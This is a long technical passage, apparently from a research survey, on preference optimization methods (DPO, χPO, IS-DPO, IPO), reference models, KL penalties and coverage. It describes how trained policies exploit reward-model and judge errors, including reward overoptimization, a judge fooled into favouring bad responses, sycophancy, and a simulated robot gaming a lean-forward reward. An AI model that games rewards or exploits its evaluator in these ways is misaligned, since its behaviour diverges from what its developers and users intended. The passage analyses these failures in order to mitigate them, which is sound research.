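Displacement is one way for a policy to end up giving responses that the data say little about. Coverage is the extent to which the preference data include the responses that the trained model may come to produce. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure it for data sampled from the reference model:

C(π) = average over responses y from π of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

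A policy identical to the reference has C = 1, and a larger value means poorer coverage. The formula matters because it limits how wrong a learned reward can be. Let Δ(y) be the error in the estimated reward of response y. Averaging |Δ| over the policy's responses is the same as averaging (π/π_ref) × |Δ| over the reference's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

average error under π ≤ √(C(π) × average squared error under π_ref)

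A reward estimate that is accurate on the training data can therefore be off by a factor of √C on the policy's own responses. Overoptimization arises when the policy moves toward responses whose reward is overestimated.

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, which shrinks large values. Suppose a policy gives some response 10% of the time that the reference gives once in 10,000, and otherwise behaves like the reference. The KL divergence is only 0.6 nats, but C is about 101, so the reward error can be ten times as large. A few hundred comparisons would probably not include that response.

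Offline training, which uses a fixed dataset, has a further problem because it does not apply even this KL penalty correctly. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, expand the loss around a margin of zero. For DPO, this gives:

loss ≈ log 2 − (β/2) × average h + (β²/8) × average h²

The term with h rewards a wider margin, and the term with h² acts as the regularizer. If the pairs come from the current policy, the gradient of the h² term points in the same direction as that of the KL divergence. If they come from the reference model, this holds only near the start of training. Once the policy has moved, the h² term also lowers the probability of both responses in the pair, which raises the probability of everything else.

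Nguyen and colleagues checked this in a problem with four possible responses. With a strong penalty (large β), the two gradients nearly agreed. As β fell and the policy moved further from the reference, the agreement dropped quickly and could become negative. When it was negative, the regularizer pushed the policy away from the reference.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues propose penalizing the ratio itself as well as its logarithm. Their method, χPO, adds a chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. The chi-squared divergence is equivalent to C(π), apart from a constant and a scaling factor, so penalizing it penalizes poor coverage directly. Let z be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. DPO's implied reward is β log z, and χPO's is:

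β(z + log z)

χPO also clips the difference between two implied rewards to a fixed range, but otherwise leaves the DPO loss unchanged. The table shows how large a ratio a reward of 1 produces if we ignore the requirement that probabilities sum to 1.

| β | Ratio under DPO | Ratio under χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 7.9 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 95 |

The difference is large for rare responses and small for common ones. Suppose one response has a reward 1 higher than all others, and β is 0.1. If the reference gives that response once in 10,000 times, the best policy gives it 69% of the time with the KL penalty alone but only 0.09% of the time with the combined penalty. If the reference already gives it 60% of the time, both policies give it more than 99.9% of the time. χPO also does little to stop a response from becoming rarer, because z is then close to zero and the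 logarithm dominates.

In an example by Huang and colleagues, a safe response has a reward of 0.5 and makes up half of the reference's output. Two other responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, each appear with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The data often contain neither, so the learner may guess wrong about which is better. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, after a wrong guess DPO gives the zero-reward response about 96% of the time, and χPO about 0.5%. DPO also cuts the safe response from 50% to 4%, although the data cover it best. This is another case of likelihood displacement, which Huang and colleagues likewise trace to the restricted set of policies the learner can represent.

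A larger β would protect DPO from the wrong guess but also keep it near the reference, which gives the safe response only half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that no value of β gives DPO a good result in a more elaborate version of this example.

Their main theorem compares χPO with any other policy π*. With probability at least 1 − δ and a suitable β, χPO's average true reward falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times:

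V × e^(2R) × √(C(π*) × log(|Π| / δ) / n)

Here, R is the largest possible reward, V limits the differences between implied rewards, and |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent. The term C(π*) is important because it requires the data to cover only the policy that χPO is competing with, whereas the corresponding guarantee for DPO requires the data to cover every policy that training might reach.

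The theorem assumes that preferences follow Bradley-Terry, that the pairs come from the reference, that the network can represent the ideal policy and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. The best β depends on C(π*), which the developer does not know, so the bound grows with C(π*) rather than its square root. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a guarantee of this kind if preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry.

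The bound weakens when annotators agree strongly, because the factor e^(2R) is the square of the most lopsided odds that the reward range allows. If 99% of annotators can prefer the same response in a pair, the factor is at least 99², or 9,801. If all of them can, the factor is infinite. Huang and colleagues regard this as an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model and note that all earlier guarantees share it.

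The assumption about V also limits the ratio z to roughly V/β for every response, including unrated ones. In training, however, the clipping applies only to pairs in the dataset. The χPO loss on a single pair still has many minimizers, and some of them give most of the probability to a response outside the pair. The theorem therefore rules out policy C by assuming a well-behaved set of policies, which a real network may not satisfy.

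Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. The table gives each method's win rate against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

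The methods perform about equally at the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch. χPO is less sensitive to bad settings, though it also got worse after four epochs at β = 0.05.

### Importance weights and conformal sets

Nguyen and colleagues' method, IS-DPO, corrects the regularizer by multiplying each pair's loss by the product of the two responses' ratios, π/π_ref. If the policy is twice as likely as the reference model to give each response, the pair gets a weight of four. In theory, this lets a fixed dataset stand in for fresh samples from the current policy. They cap the weights because a few very large ones would otherwise dominate training.

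In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to summarize Reddit posts, with a separate reward model as the ground truth. At β = 0.01, most of the other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse. IS-DPO and χPO avoided this. IS-DPO settled at a KL divergence of about 30 nats and did not need a held-out set to decide when to stop.

During training, the policy became less likely to give the responses in the dataset, so IS-DPO gave them less weight and the updates faded. Reweighting cannot add a response that the dataset lacks. If the policy has already moved to unrated responses, IS-DPO mostly stops pushing it further but does not pull it back.

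On conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 rated IS-DPO's answers above the dataset's preferred ones 74% of the time, compared with 71% for DPO and 67% for χPO. On AlpacaEval 2, χPO scored 6.9%, IS-DPO 6.3% and DPO 5.8%. Neither remedy is clearly better than the other, and at ordinary settings both change the results only modestly.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, limit the margin according to how reliable the labels appear. They first train a pilot model with DPO. They then apply conformal prediction, which uses separate labeled pairs to measure how often the pilot's predictions are badly wrong, and from this produces a set of plausible outcomes for each new pair. If only one response could plausibly win, training favors it up to a maximum implied preference probability, such as 90%. If either could win, the target margin is zero.

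A maximum of 90% gives unanimous labels the same finite target as label smoothing at 0.1. The guarantee requires a correct preference model, calibration pairs that resemble future ones, and adequate coverage. Liu, Xu and colleagues also prove that the caution can leave a permanent bias, which more unlabeled pairs do not remove.

The test on Qwen3-8B used rankings of six responses. The trained model ranked 66.6% of pairs correctly, against 66.5% for DPO, and the sets of plausible rankings were 2.8% smaller on average. Both measures use only responses already in the dataset. The method limits the margin within a pair more carefully than DPO does, but like DPO, it has no term for responses outside that pair.

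### Online data

In online training, the model keeps generating new responses for a judge to label. If compliant responses start to become more likely, they appear among the samples, lose to refusals and become less likely again. The h² term in the loss also regains its link to the KL divergence, because the pairs now come from the current policy.

In online DPO, coverage can improve as training proceeds, because a better policy produces more informative pairs, which further improve the policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that if each batch is large enough relative to the initial coverage, the error shrinks by a constant factor every round.

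An experiment on an assistant that adjusts audio settings fits this account. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared offline DPO with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, and measured how often the output had the required format. DPO broke down when β was low, while GRPO kept a 100% success rate even with no KL penalty. But correct format is unusually easy to reward, so this doesn't show that online training works without a penalty when the judge is less reliable.

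Sampling from the model once, before training, is not enough. In the refusal experiment, pairs sampled this way soon stopped representing what the model would say. Frequent sampling helps only while the model still produces both refusals and compliant responses. If a model refuses half the time, half of its pairs contain one of each, but if it refuses 0.1% of the time, only 0.2% do, and most labels compare one harmful answer with another.

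Fresh responses may also explain less of the advantage than this account suggests. Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments in which online methods also overoptimized, though less severely, and differences in data coverage could not convincingly explain the gap. Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attribute much of the benefit of repeated rounds of DPO to the separate preference model that labels the new pairs. Their offline method, DP3O, uses such a model without the repeated rounds. It performed about as well as iterative DPO on chat and other tasks, with about 42% less training time. Better labels on old responses may therefore be a good substitute for new responses when the goal is general quality. They would not have been in the refusal experiment, because labeling a pair of refusals more accurately still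 leaves compliance unrated.

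## What does the choice of reference model build in?

Preference optimization multiplies the reference model's odds, so a response that the reference model rarely gives needs a larger majority of annotators to prefer it. The table shows how large that majority must be for the best policy to give the response half the time.

| How often the reference gives the response | Majority needed, β = 0.1 | Majority needed, β = 1 |
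|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 61% | 99% |
| Once in a million | 80% | 99.9999% |
| Once in a trillion | 94% | All but one in a trillion |
| Never | Impossible | Impossible |

In the last row, even a unanimous vote can't raise the response's probability above zero, because any probability on it would make the KL divergence infinite. Language models give every token some probability, so the network itself doesn't produce true zeros. But a tiny probability has much the same effect when the training data are sampled from the model itself, because a response that is never sampled can't win a comparison.

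Experiments by Liu and colleagues show the head start. After DPO with β = 0.1, Mistral-7B's implied reward ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, but the model gave the better response the higher probability in only 49.5% of them. So in at least 22% of pairs, training raised the odds of the better response, but not enough to reverse the reference model's ranking. That ranking probably partly reflects length rather than quality.

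### When annotators share a bias

Annotators can share a taste for something that has nothing to do with quality, such as longer answers or a certain kind of name. DPO treats it as quality and amplifies it. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tried to remove such a taste by adding a bias term, θ, to the probability that DPO assigns to each label:

σ(βh + θd)

Here d is 1 if only the preferred response has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts θ together with the model, and the developer discards θ afterwards.

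The labels cannot determine how much of the preference belongs in θ. Suppose two responses differ only in the name signed at the end, and 73% of annotators prefer the one with a woman's name. The log-odds are 1, so θ = 1 with βh = 0 fits the votes perfectly, and so does θ = 0 with βh = 1. In the first case, the model signs with women's names as often as the reference model did. In the second, with β at 0.1, the odds of a woman's name rise 22,000-fold. Ferrara and colleagues prove that no set of votes is enough to distinguish a bias that every annotator shares from a real difference in quality.

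In practice, the training setup determines the outcome, and nothing in it pushes the model toward an even split. The margin and θ both start at zero, and θ learns much faster, so θ should absorb the shared preference and leave the model near the reference's own rate of the attribute.

To test the method, Ferrara and colleagues signed UltraFeedback responses with first names that signal gender and race. They then simulated 60 annotators whose average bias toward women's names and toward names common among Black Americans was about 1 in log-odds. The table gives the probability of each kind of name, averaged over three seeds for the trained models.

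| Model | Kind of name | Reference | DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Woman-coded | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Black-coded | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Woman-coded | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Black-coded | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% |

BA-DPO clearly removes most of the shift. The evidence that it returns a model to the reference's rate, rather than to parity, is weaker. Ferrara and colleagues cite the third row, where the reference is at 46.5% and the corrected model at 49.2%, but 49.2% is closer to parity than to the reference. A small remainder of the annotators' bias pushes all four rates up, which could also explain that row. The references were too balanced for a clear test (the smaller one by design). A reference that used women's names 20% of the time would allow a clear test.

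A developer who wants a particular rate can state it, and the formula for the offset is short:

offset to the reward = β × (log-odds of the target rate − log-odds of the current rate)

Ferrara and colleagues applied such an offset to the small DPO model, after calibrating it because the exact value fell short. The rates dropped from 96% and 99% to 50% and 47%, without new labels. The method requires a rate that people accept as fair, which not every attribute has. On MultiPref, a dataset with real annotators, DPO lengthened the small model's answers from 289 tokens to 385, and BA-DPO removed about half of the increase. The baseline was 289 tokens only because the reference model's answers were that long.

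A limit on the total KL divergence would do little to prevent shifts like these. In one run, the small DPO model's answers averaged 213 tokens and diverged from the reference by 0.037 nats per token, or about 8 nats per answer. The shift from 50% to 96% women's names accounts for only about 0.5 of those nats.

Even the reference's rate of Black-coded names depends on how one measures it. The small reference gave these names 52% of the total probability, but 79% of the signed answers it generated used one. Many Black-coded names share a first token, such as "La" or "De", while the probability of white-coded names is spread over many first tokens. The sampling method discards the least likely tokens, so it removed mostly white-coded names.

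### Preferences before or after distillation

Developers often produce a small model by distillation, which trains a student on a larger model's output. The student keeps the larger model's common responses but tends to lose rare ones. If the student then serves as the reference for preference optimization, those rare responses start with an even lower probability than they had in the larger model. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, compared this order with the reverse, in which the larger model goes through preference training before distillation.

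The first experiment used points on a plane instead of text. The true distribution had eight clusters, the larger model had six, and the students distilled from it had four or three. The reward was highest near one chosen cluster. Before preference training, the larger model already produced more than twice as many points in the highest-reward region as the three-cluster student. Over 20 seeds, preference training the larger model before distillation led to higher rewards and more points near the target with PPO, DPO and GRPO. Training the student for longer did not close the gap.

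The next experiment compared a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 language model with a 135-million-parameter student from the same family. The reward for a text was based on its probability under a separate target model. Training on preferences first again gave higher rewards, averaged over three seeds. The final model also covered more of the original distribution with PPO, but slightly less with DPO.

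This is reasonable evidence for the order of the steps, at least in small models, but weaker evidence for the explanation. The larger network has more capacity as well as better coverage, and either could help. The target model was also distilled from text sampled at a low temperature, which favors the teacher's most typical output. The reward therefore favored common text, but the theory is about rare behavior.

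Cha and Cho also argue that DPO's gradient vanishes if the reference gives the preferred response very little probability. This isn't true at the start of training, because the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has the same weight in the gradient. But that weight can shrink too early. At β = 0.1, a margin of 20 reduces it to about a quarter of its initial value, and by then a response that started with a probability of one in a trillion has reached only about one in 2,000.

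### What a customer can change

Companies that buy access to a finished model inherit the vendor's starting point, and many can change only the prompt. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) measured how often added context could overturn a model's default advice. The test had 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a more commercial one. In one dilemma, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either stop production or continue while monitoring the contamination.

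Park first asked about each dilemma neutrally, then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, and sampled 50 answers for each version. A reversal means the cautious option lost its majority. Park counted only dilemmas where the model chose the cautious option at least half the time under the neutral prompt.

| Model | Cautious answers, neutral prompt | Reversals under pressure |
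|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 49% | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 89% | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Park describes the answers a customer can obtain as those within some KL divergence of the vendor's default. Moving a model to 50% caution takes at least 0.51 nats if it starts at 90%, 1.61 if it starts at 99%, and 2.76 if it starts at 99.9%. A stronger default is therefore harder to overturn, and the two Llama models fit this pattern. But the default doesn't fully explain reversal rates, which were very different for GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 even though both chose caution in every neutral sample.

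Three short prompts per dilemma are not enough to support Park's conclusion that better prompting cannot solve the problem, and the study did not test further training. When a customer can fine-tune the model, the vendor's version becomes the reference, and 1.61 nats is a small distance compared with the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed in their style experiments.

A second test shows that later training can change a starting model's leanings. When asked to rank five groups by priority in business decisions, the base Llama model put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers 8%, while the instruct version put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers 42%. Meta's later training had reversed the order, so anyone who fine-tunes the instruct model inherits Meta's choices more than the patterns in the pretraining text.

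### Borrowing a stronger reference

The reference does not have to be a copy of the model being trained. Liu and colleagues also ran DPO with two stronger models as the reference. The table gives the best AlpacaEval2 score over several values of β.

| Reference | Reference's own score | Mistral-7B after DPO | Tulu-2-7B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model itself | 7.57 (Mistral), 8.50 (Tulu) | 16.25 | 10.46 |
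| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 | 11.17 |

When the reference is a different model from the starting model, the margin is not zero at the start of training. A strong penalty then pulls the policy's odds on each pair toward those of the stronger reference model, so DPO partly becomes imitation. Consistent with this, the best β was 1 in the two pairings that helped, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when the starting model was its own reference, and after training Mistral-7B scored just below its reference model.

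Liu and colleagues suspect that a reference model must be similar to the model being trained in order to help. Mistral-7B shares a base model with its helpful reference, and Tulu-2-7B comes from the Llama family. The evidence covers only four pairings, though, and Tulu's gain over its own reference was only 0.7 points. Using another model as the reference also brings in the views that model tends to express and the requests it tends to refuse, neither of which AlpacaEval2 measures.

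### Moving the reference during training

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) updates the reference model during training to follow the policy. The hard version copies the policy's weights into the reference at fixed intervals. The soft version blends a share α of the policy's weights into the reference after every step.

The effect on the optimum is easy to calculate. If DPO reaches its optimum, the reference resets, and this happens K times with the same votes, then:

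new odds = original odds × (p / (1 − p))^(K/β)

With a moving reference, ten rounds at β = 1 have the same target policy as one run at β = 0.1. The penalty limits how far the model moves in each round, but the total movement can keep growing.

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The model scored 8.5% before preference training. The KTO loss needs only responses labeled good or bad, not preference pairs.

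| Loss | Fixed reference | Soft updates, α = 0.8 | Hard updates, every 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |

The gains for DPO and IPO are large, though the fixed-reference scores come from an earlier study whose setup Gorbatovski and colleagues replicated. Both methods gained less when training started from Meta's own instruct model.

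Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether a moving reference does more than weaken the penalty, which lowering β would also do. They varied β for each method on a smaller model. At large divergences from the original model, runs with a moving reference got better ratings from GPT-4 than fixed-reference runs at the same divergence. The researchers' explanation is that DPO's loss flattens as the margin grows, which makes it hard to reverse a drift toward responses outside the data, and that resetting the reference restores the slope. This explains IPO's gain less well, because its squared loss has the same curvature at every margin. For IPO, the extra room to move after each reset may matter more.

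The update rate needs tuning for each task. When Pythia-2.8B was trained to summarize Reddit posts with α = 0.8, GPT-4 preferred the summaries from ordinary DPO 75% of the time and those from the moving reference 19%. With hard updates every 512 steps, it preferred the moving reference 47% to 42%. The method assumes that distance from the original model is harmless as long as training on the labels keeps improving the answers.

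### Training without a reference

Removing π_ref from the DPO loss leaves a comparison of raw log-probabilities:

−log σ(β log π(y_w | x) − β log π(y_l | x))

Liu and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus of strength β. This amounts to using a uniform reference, as in Xiao and colleagues' vote-matching method. When Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B this way, its best score was 12.84 and its answers averaged 745 tokens, compared with 16.25 and 359 tokens for DPO.

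Without a reference model, a method needs another way to handle differences in answer length. Suppose each token in a typical answer has a log-probability of −1. A 100-token answer then totals −100, and a 200-token answer −200. If annotators prefer the longer answer, a loss that compares these totals without a reference starts with the preferred answer 100 nats behind. DPO cancels this gap by subtracting the reference's log-probabilities. SimPO, which has no reference, divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, so both answers score −1. This assumes that the average log-probability per token is a fair measure of how strongly the model favors an answer.

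ORPO, another such method, adds a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred responses, as supervised fine-tuning does. These responses then act as the anchor. This works well if they are good, but a preferred response may only be the better of two bad ones.

ORPO's published score in a comparable setting was 14.7. Zephyr, an earlier DPO model trained from the same starting model with β at 0.1, scored 13.4, but Liu and colleagues got 16.25 from DPO with β at 0.01. Whether ORPO or DPO looked better therefore depended on β. Both methods start from an earlier model's weights, so that model's habits can persist if training is short, even with ORPO, whose loss doesn't refer to those weights.

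### Repeated rounds

Developers who train in rounds often generate the next batch of responses with the latest model and also use it as the next reference. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyzes this loop for IPO, with one parameter for how much of the new data comes from the current policy and another for how far the reference moves toward that policy.

Suppose IPO is choosing between two responses, and the reference is fully reset to the current model after every round. Each round then adds (p − 0.5)/β to the log-odds of one response, where p is the share of annotators who prefer it. If p is 51%, β is 0.1 and the model starts evenly split, the probability of the favored response rises to 99.3% after 50 rounds. If the original reference is kept instead, the probability reaches 52.5% in the first round and stays there.

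The choice of responses to compare can add to this concentration. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and both nearly always beat many poor responses. If 98% of the sampled responses are poor, A and B have almost the same win rate, and one IPO round at β = 0.1 multiplies A's odds over B by 1.02. If only A and B appear in the data, the factor is 2.7. As a model improves, it produces fewer poor responses, so later rounds do more to raise the odds of the preferred good responses over the other good ones.

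*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that the loop can collapse toward extreme policies when preferences are strongly transitive. This means that if response A is preferred to B, and B to C, then A is preferred to C at least as strongly as in either of those two comparisons. Bradley-Terry preferences always meet this condition.

Cyclic preferences produce oscillation instead. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 75% to 25%. With β at 0.1, all data from the current policy and a full reset after each round, the best IPO policies are:

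| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 26% | 21% | 54% |
| 5 | 15% | 83% | 2% |
| 7 | 95% | 4% | 0.3% |

The swings grow because the model keeps moving toward whichever response beats its currently most probable response. A larger β slows the swings but can't stop them if the reference resets fully. Keeping the original reference can stop them. If that reference gives the three responses equal probability, a model that starts near an even split settles there when β is above about 0.14, but not when it is lower. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves more generally that the loop converges for some combinations of settings. It also reports that oscillation occurs when updates are aggressive and most data come from the current policy, and that DPO behaves similarly.

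A fixed reference does not guarantee varied responses, however. Cha and Cho used one when they trained SmolLM2 with online DPO, with β at 0.7 and new pairs in each of up to 2,000 rounds. The reward gap between preferred and rejected responses rose at first, then fell sharply as the model began to repeat a few nearly identical sentences. The model learned little from comparisons between such sentences, so Cha and Cho used the checkpoint where the gap was largest.

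### Dropping the KL term, and estimating it

Most RLHF implementations still have a KL penalty, but several recent recipes for models that use tools have dropped it. Even without the penalty, the starting model determines which solutions training can find, because a reward can only reinforce solutions that the model produces. If a model solves a problem by an unusual method once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 0.6% chance of containing that method.

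Developers who keep the penalty must estimate it from samples, and the estimate can be noisy. Some of the smallest divergences that Ferrara and colleagues estimated were negative, although a true KL divergence cannot be. Let ρ be a response's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. Both −log ρ and ρ − 1 − log ρ equal the KL divergence when averaged over the policy's responses. The second is attractive because it is never negative for any single response.

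But a good estimate of the divergence can have the wrong gradient. If code differentiates the estimate on a fixed batch, it ignores the fact that changing the policy also changes which responses appear. Working through the derivatives for fresh samples gives:

| How the code applies the penalty | What it penalizes on average |
|---|---|
| Subtracts −log ρ from the reward | KL(π, π_ref), as intended |
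| Differentiates −log ρ | Nothing |
| Differentiates (log ρ)² / 2 | KL(π, π_ref), as intended |
| Differentiates ρ − 1 − log ρ | KL(π_ref, π), the opposite direction |

The original GRPO objective uses the last form. The direction matters most when training should eliminate a behavior. In the earlier example, where the reference refuses a dangerous request 60% of the time, the intended penalty at β = 0.1 leads to a refusal rate of 99.997%. The penalty in the opposite direction grows without limit as the probability of complying approaches zero, so the best policy refuses only 96% of the time.

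## Is staying near the reference a form of caution?

Developers who keep the KL penalty often defend it as a precaution. Ziegler and colleagues argued that it keeps the policy where the reward model's scores are still valid. If so, a developer who distrusts the reward model might want a large β even when the reference model is mediocre.

Good evidence shows that reward models become less reliable away from their training data, but it is less clear that a limit on KL divergence protects against the outcomes people worry about most.

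### Where the scores stop being reliable

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can move before its reward model becomes an unreliable guide. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced the annotators with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, then trained language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

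The proxy score kept rising during training, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that this formula fits reinforcement learning well:

gold score = d × (a − b log d)

The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a, so a policy could move further before quality declined. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to proxies learning rules that hold only near their training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

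This supports staying near the data more strongly than it supports the penalty itself. When they varied the penalty strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty worked like early stopping, and at a given divergence it raised the proxy score without raising the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

The formula also predicts that, under simplifying assumptions, retraining the reward model on fresh labels k times during training raises the final gold score by b × d × log k. The region where scores are reliable moves with the labeled data, while a penalty toward the original reference keeps pulling the policy back to its starting point.

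DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows a similar decline. Rafailov et al. (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO and related methods get worse at large KL divergences, often before finishing one pass through the dataset. The scaling-law formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' win rates.

### Errors that ordinary samples miss

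A reward model can look accurate near the reference and still be dangerous to optimize. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model that produces bad responses with small probability and a judge that wrongly rates those responses above good ones.

Suppose the reference gives a bad response once in 1,000 times. Good responses deserve a score of 0 and bad ones −1, but the judge scores the good ones correctly and gives the bad ones +1. On samples from the reference, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.004. But with β at 0.1, the policy that maximizes the judge's score minus the KL penalty has odds of a bad response 22,026 times higher than the reference, so 96% of its responses are bad. Its KL divergence from the reference is about 6.4 nats, within the range that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in their style experiments.

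Labeling more samples from the reference is an inefficient way to find the error. Suppose there are 100 equally rare bad responses and each label corrects the judge on only one response. Their theorem implies that after 70,000 labels on reference samples, there is a 95% probability that at least 72% of the trained model's responses would still be bad. Their alternative, envelope sampling, draws responses to label from the model that training against the uncorrected judge would produce, but gives extra weight to that model's rarer responses. About 1,500 such labels would be enough.

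A real judge would generalize from one label to similar responses, so the contrast is probably smaller in practice. But in experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced exploitation of its errors, while correcting it with reference samples did not.

### Capping how much more likely an action becomes

An older proposal, quantilization, limits the probability of each action directly. Jessica Taylor developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as those a human might take, by estimated utility, then picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best action.

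A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If actions cause harm that the utility estimate ignores, the average harm is therefore at most ten times the average under the base distribution. This holds however wrong the estimate is, as long as the harm is never negative.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that a quantilizer offers the best guaranteed performance when the utility estimate can only be too optimistic. Carey then shows that if the estimate can be too low by any amount but too high only by a limited amount, either imitating the base distribution or maximizing the estimate has a better guarantee. If the error has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

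Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize the reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximizing agents on the true goal in all three tasks. Only the most selective quantilizer (q = 0.01) did substantially better than plain imitation, and only with the hopping robot. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

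MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the cap applies to each choice separately, so over ten successive choices with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely as it was under the reference distribution.

### What a limit on KL guarantees

A KL limit gives a guarantee too, but a much looser one for rare events. Suppose an event has probability ε under the reference and a under the policy, and the KL divergence is at most K. Sorting responses into those where the event happens and those where it doesn't can only reduce the divergence, so:

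a log(a/ε) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − ε)) ≤ K

The parts without ε, a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a), are never below −log 2. The term −(1 − a) log(1 − ε) is never negative, so we can drop it. That leaves a log(1/ε) − log 2 ≤ K, or:

a ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/ε)

For a one-in-a-million event, the bound is 12% at 1 nat and 77% at 10 nats. Solving the original inequality exactly gives 10% and 76%, so the bound is nearly tight. Because ε appears inside a logarithm, the bound falls slowly as the event gets rarer. At 10 nats, even a one-in-a-trillion event could rise to 39%, and anything the reference does at least once in 22,026 times could become certain.

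A policy reaches these worst cases only if it concentrates all its divergence from the reference on one event. Training will encourage this only if the event earns a high reward, but a precaution should cover that case.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from its base distribution, and it can't raise the probability of a one-in-a-million response above one in 100,000. Another policy with the same divergence could raise it to 20%. Best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, can make a response at most n times as likely. Gao and colleagues used n up to 60,000, a divergence of about 10 nats, which could raise a one-in-a-million response to only 6%. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods of optimization, partly because a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter behavior while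 adding little KL divergence.

### What IPO guarantees at its optimum

IPO's best policy satisfies a cap of the same kind as a quantilizer's. It multiplies the reference's probability for each response by exp(w/β) and divides by Z, where w is the response's win rate. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so exp(w/β) is between 1 and exp(1/β). Z is the average of exp(w/β) over the reference's responses and lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives:

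exp(−1/β) ≤ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ exp(1/β)

At β = 1, no response can become more than 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference model. At β = 0.1, the factor is 22,026, so a one-in-a-million response can rise to at most 2.2%. The inequality also limits the KL divergence to 1/β, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1, but that limit alone would allow the same response to reach 77%.

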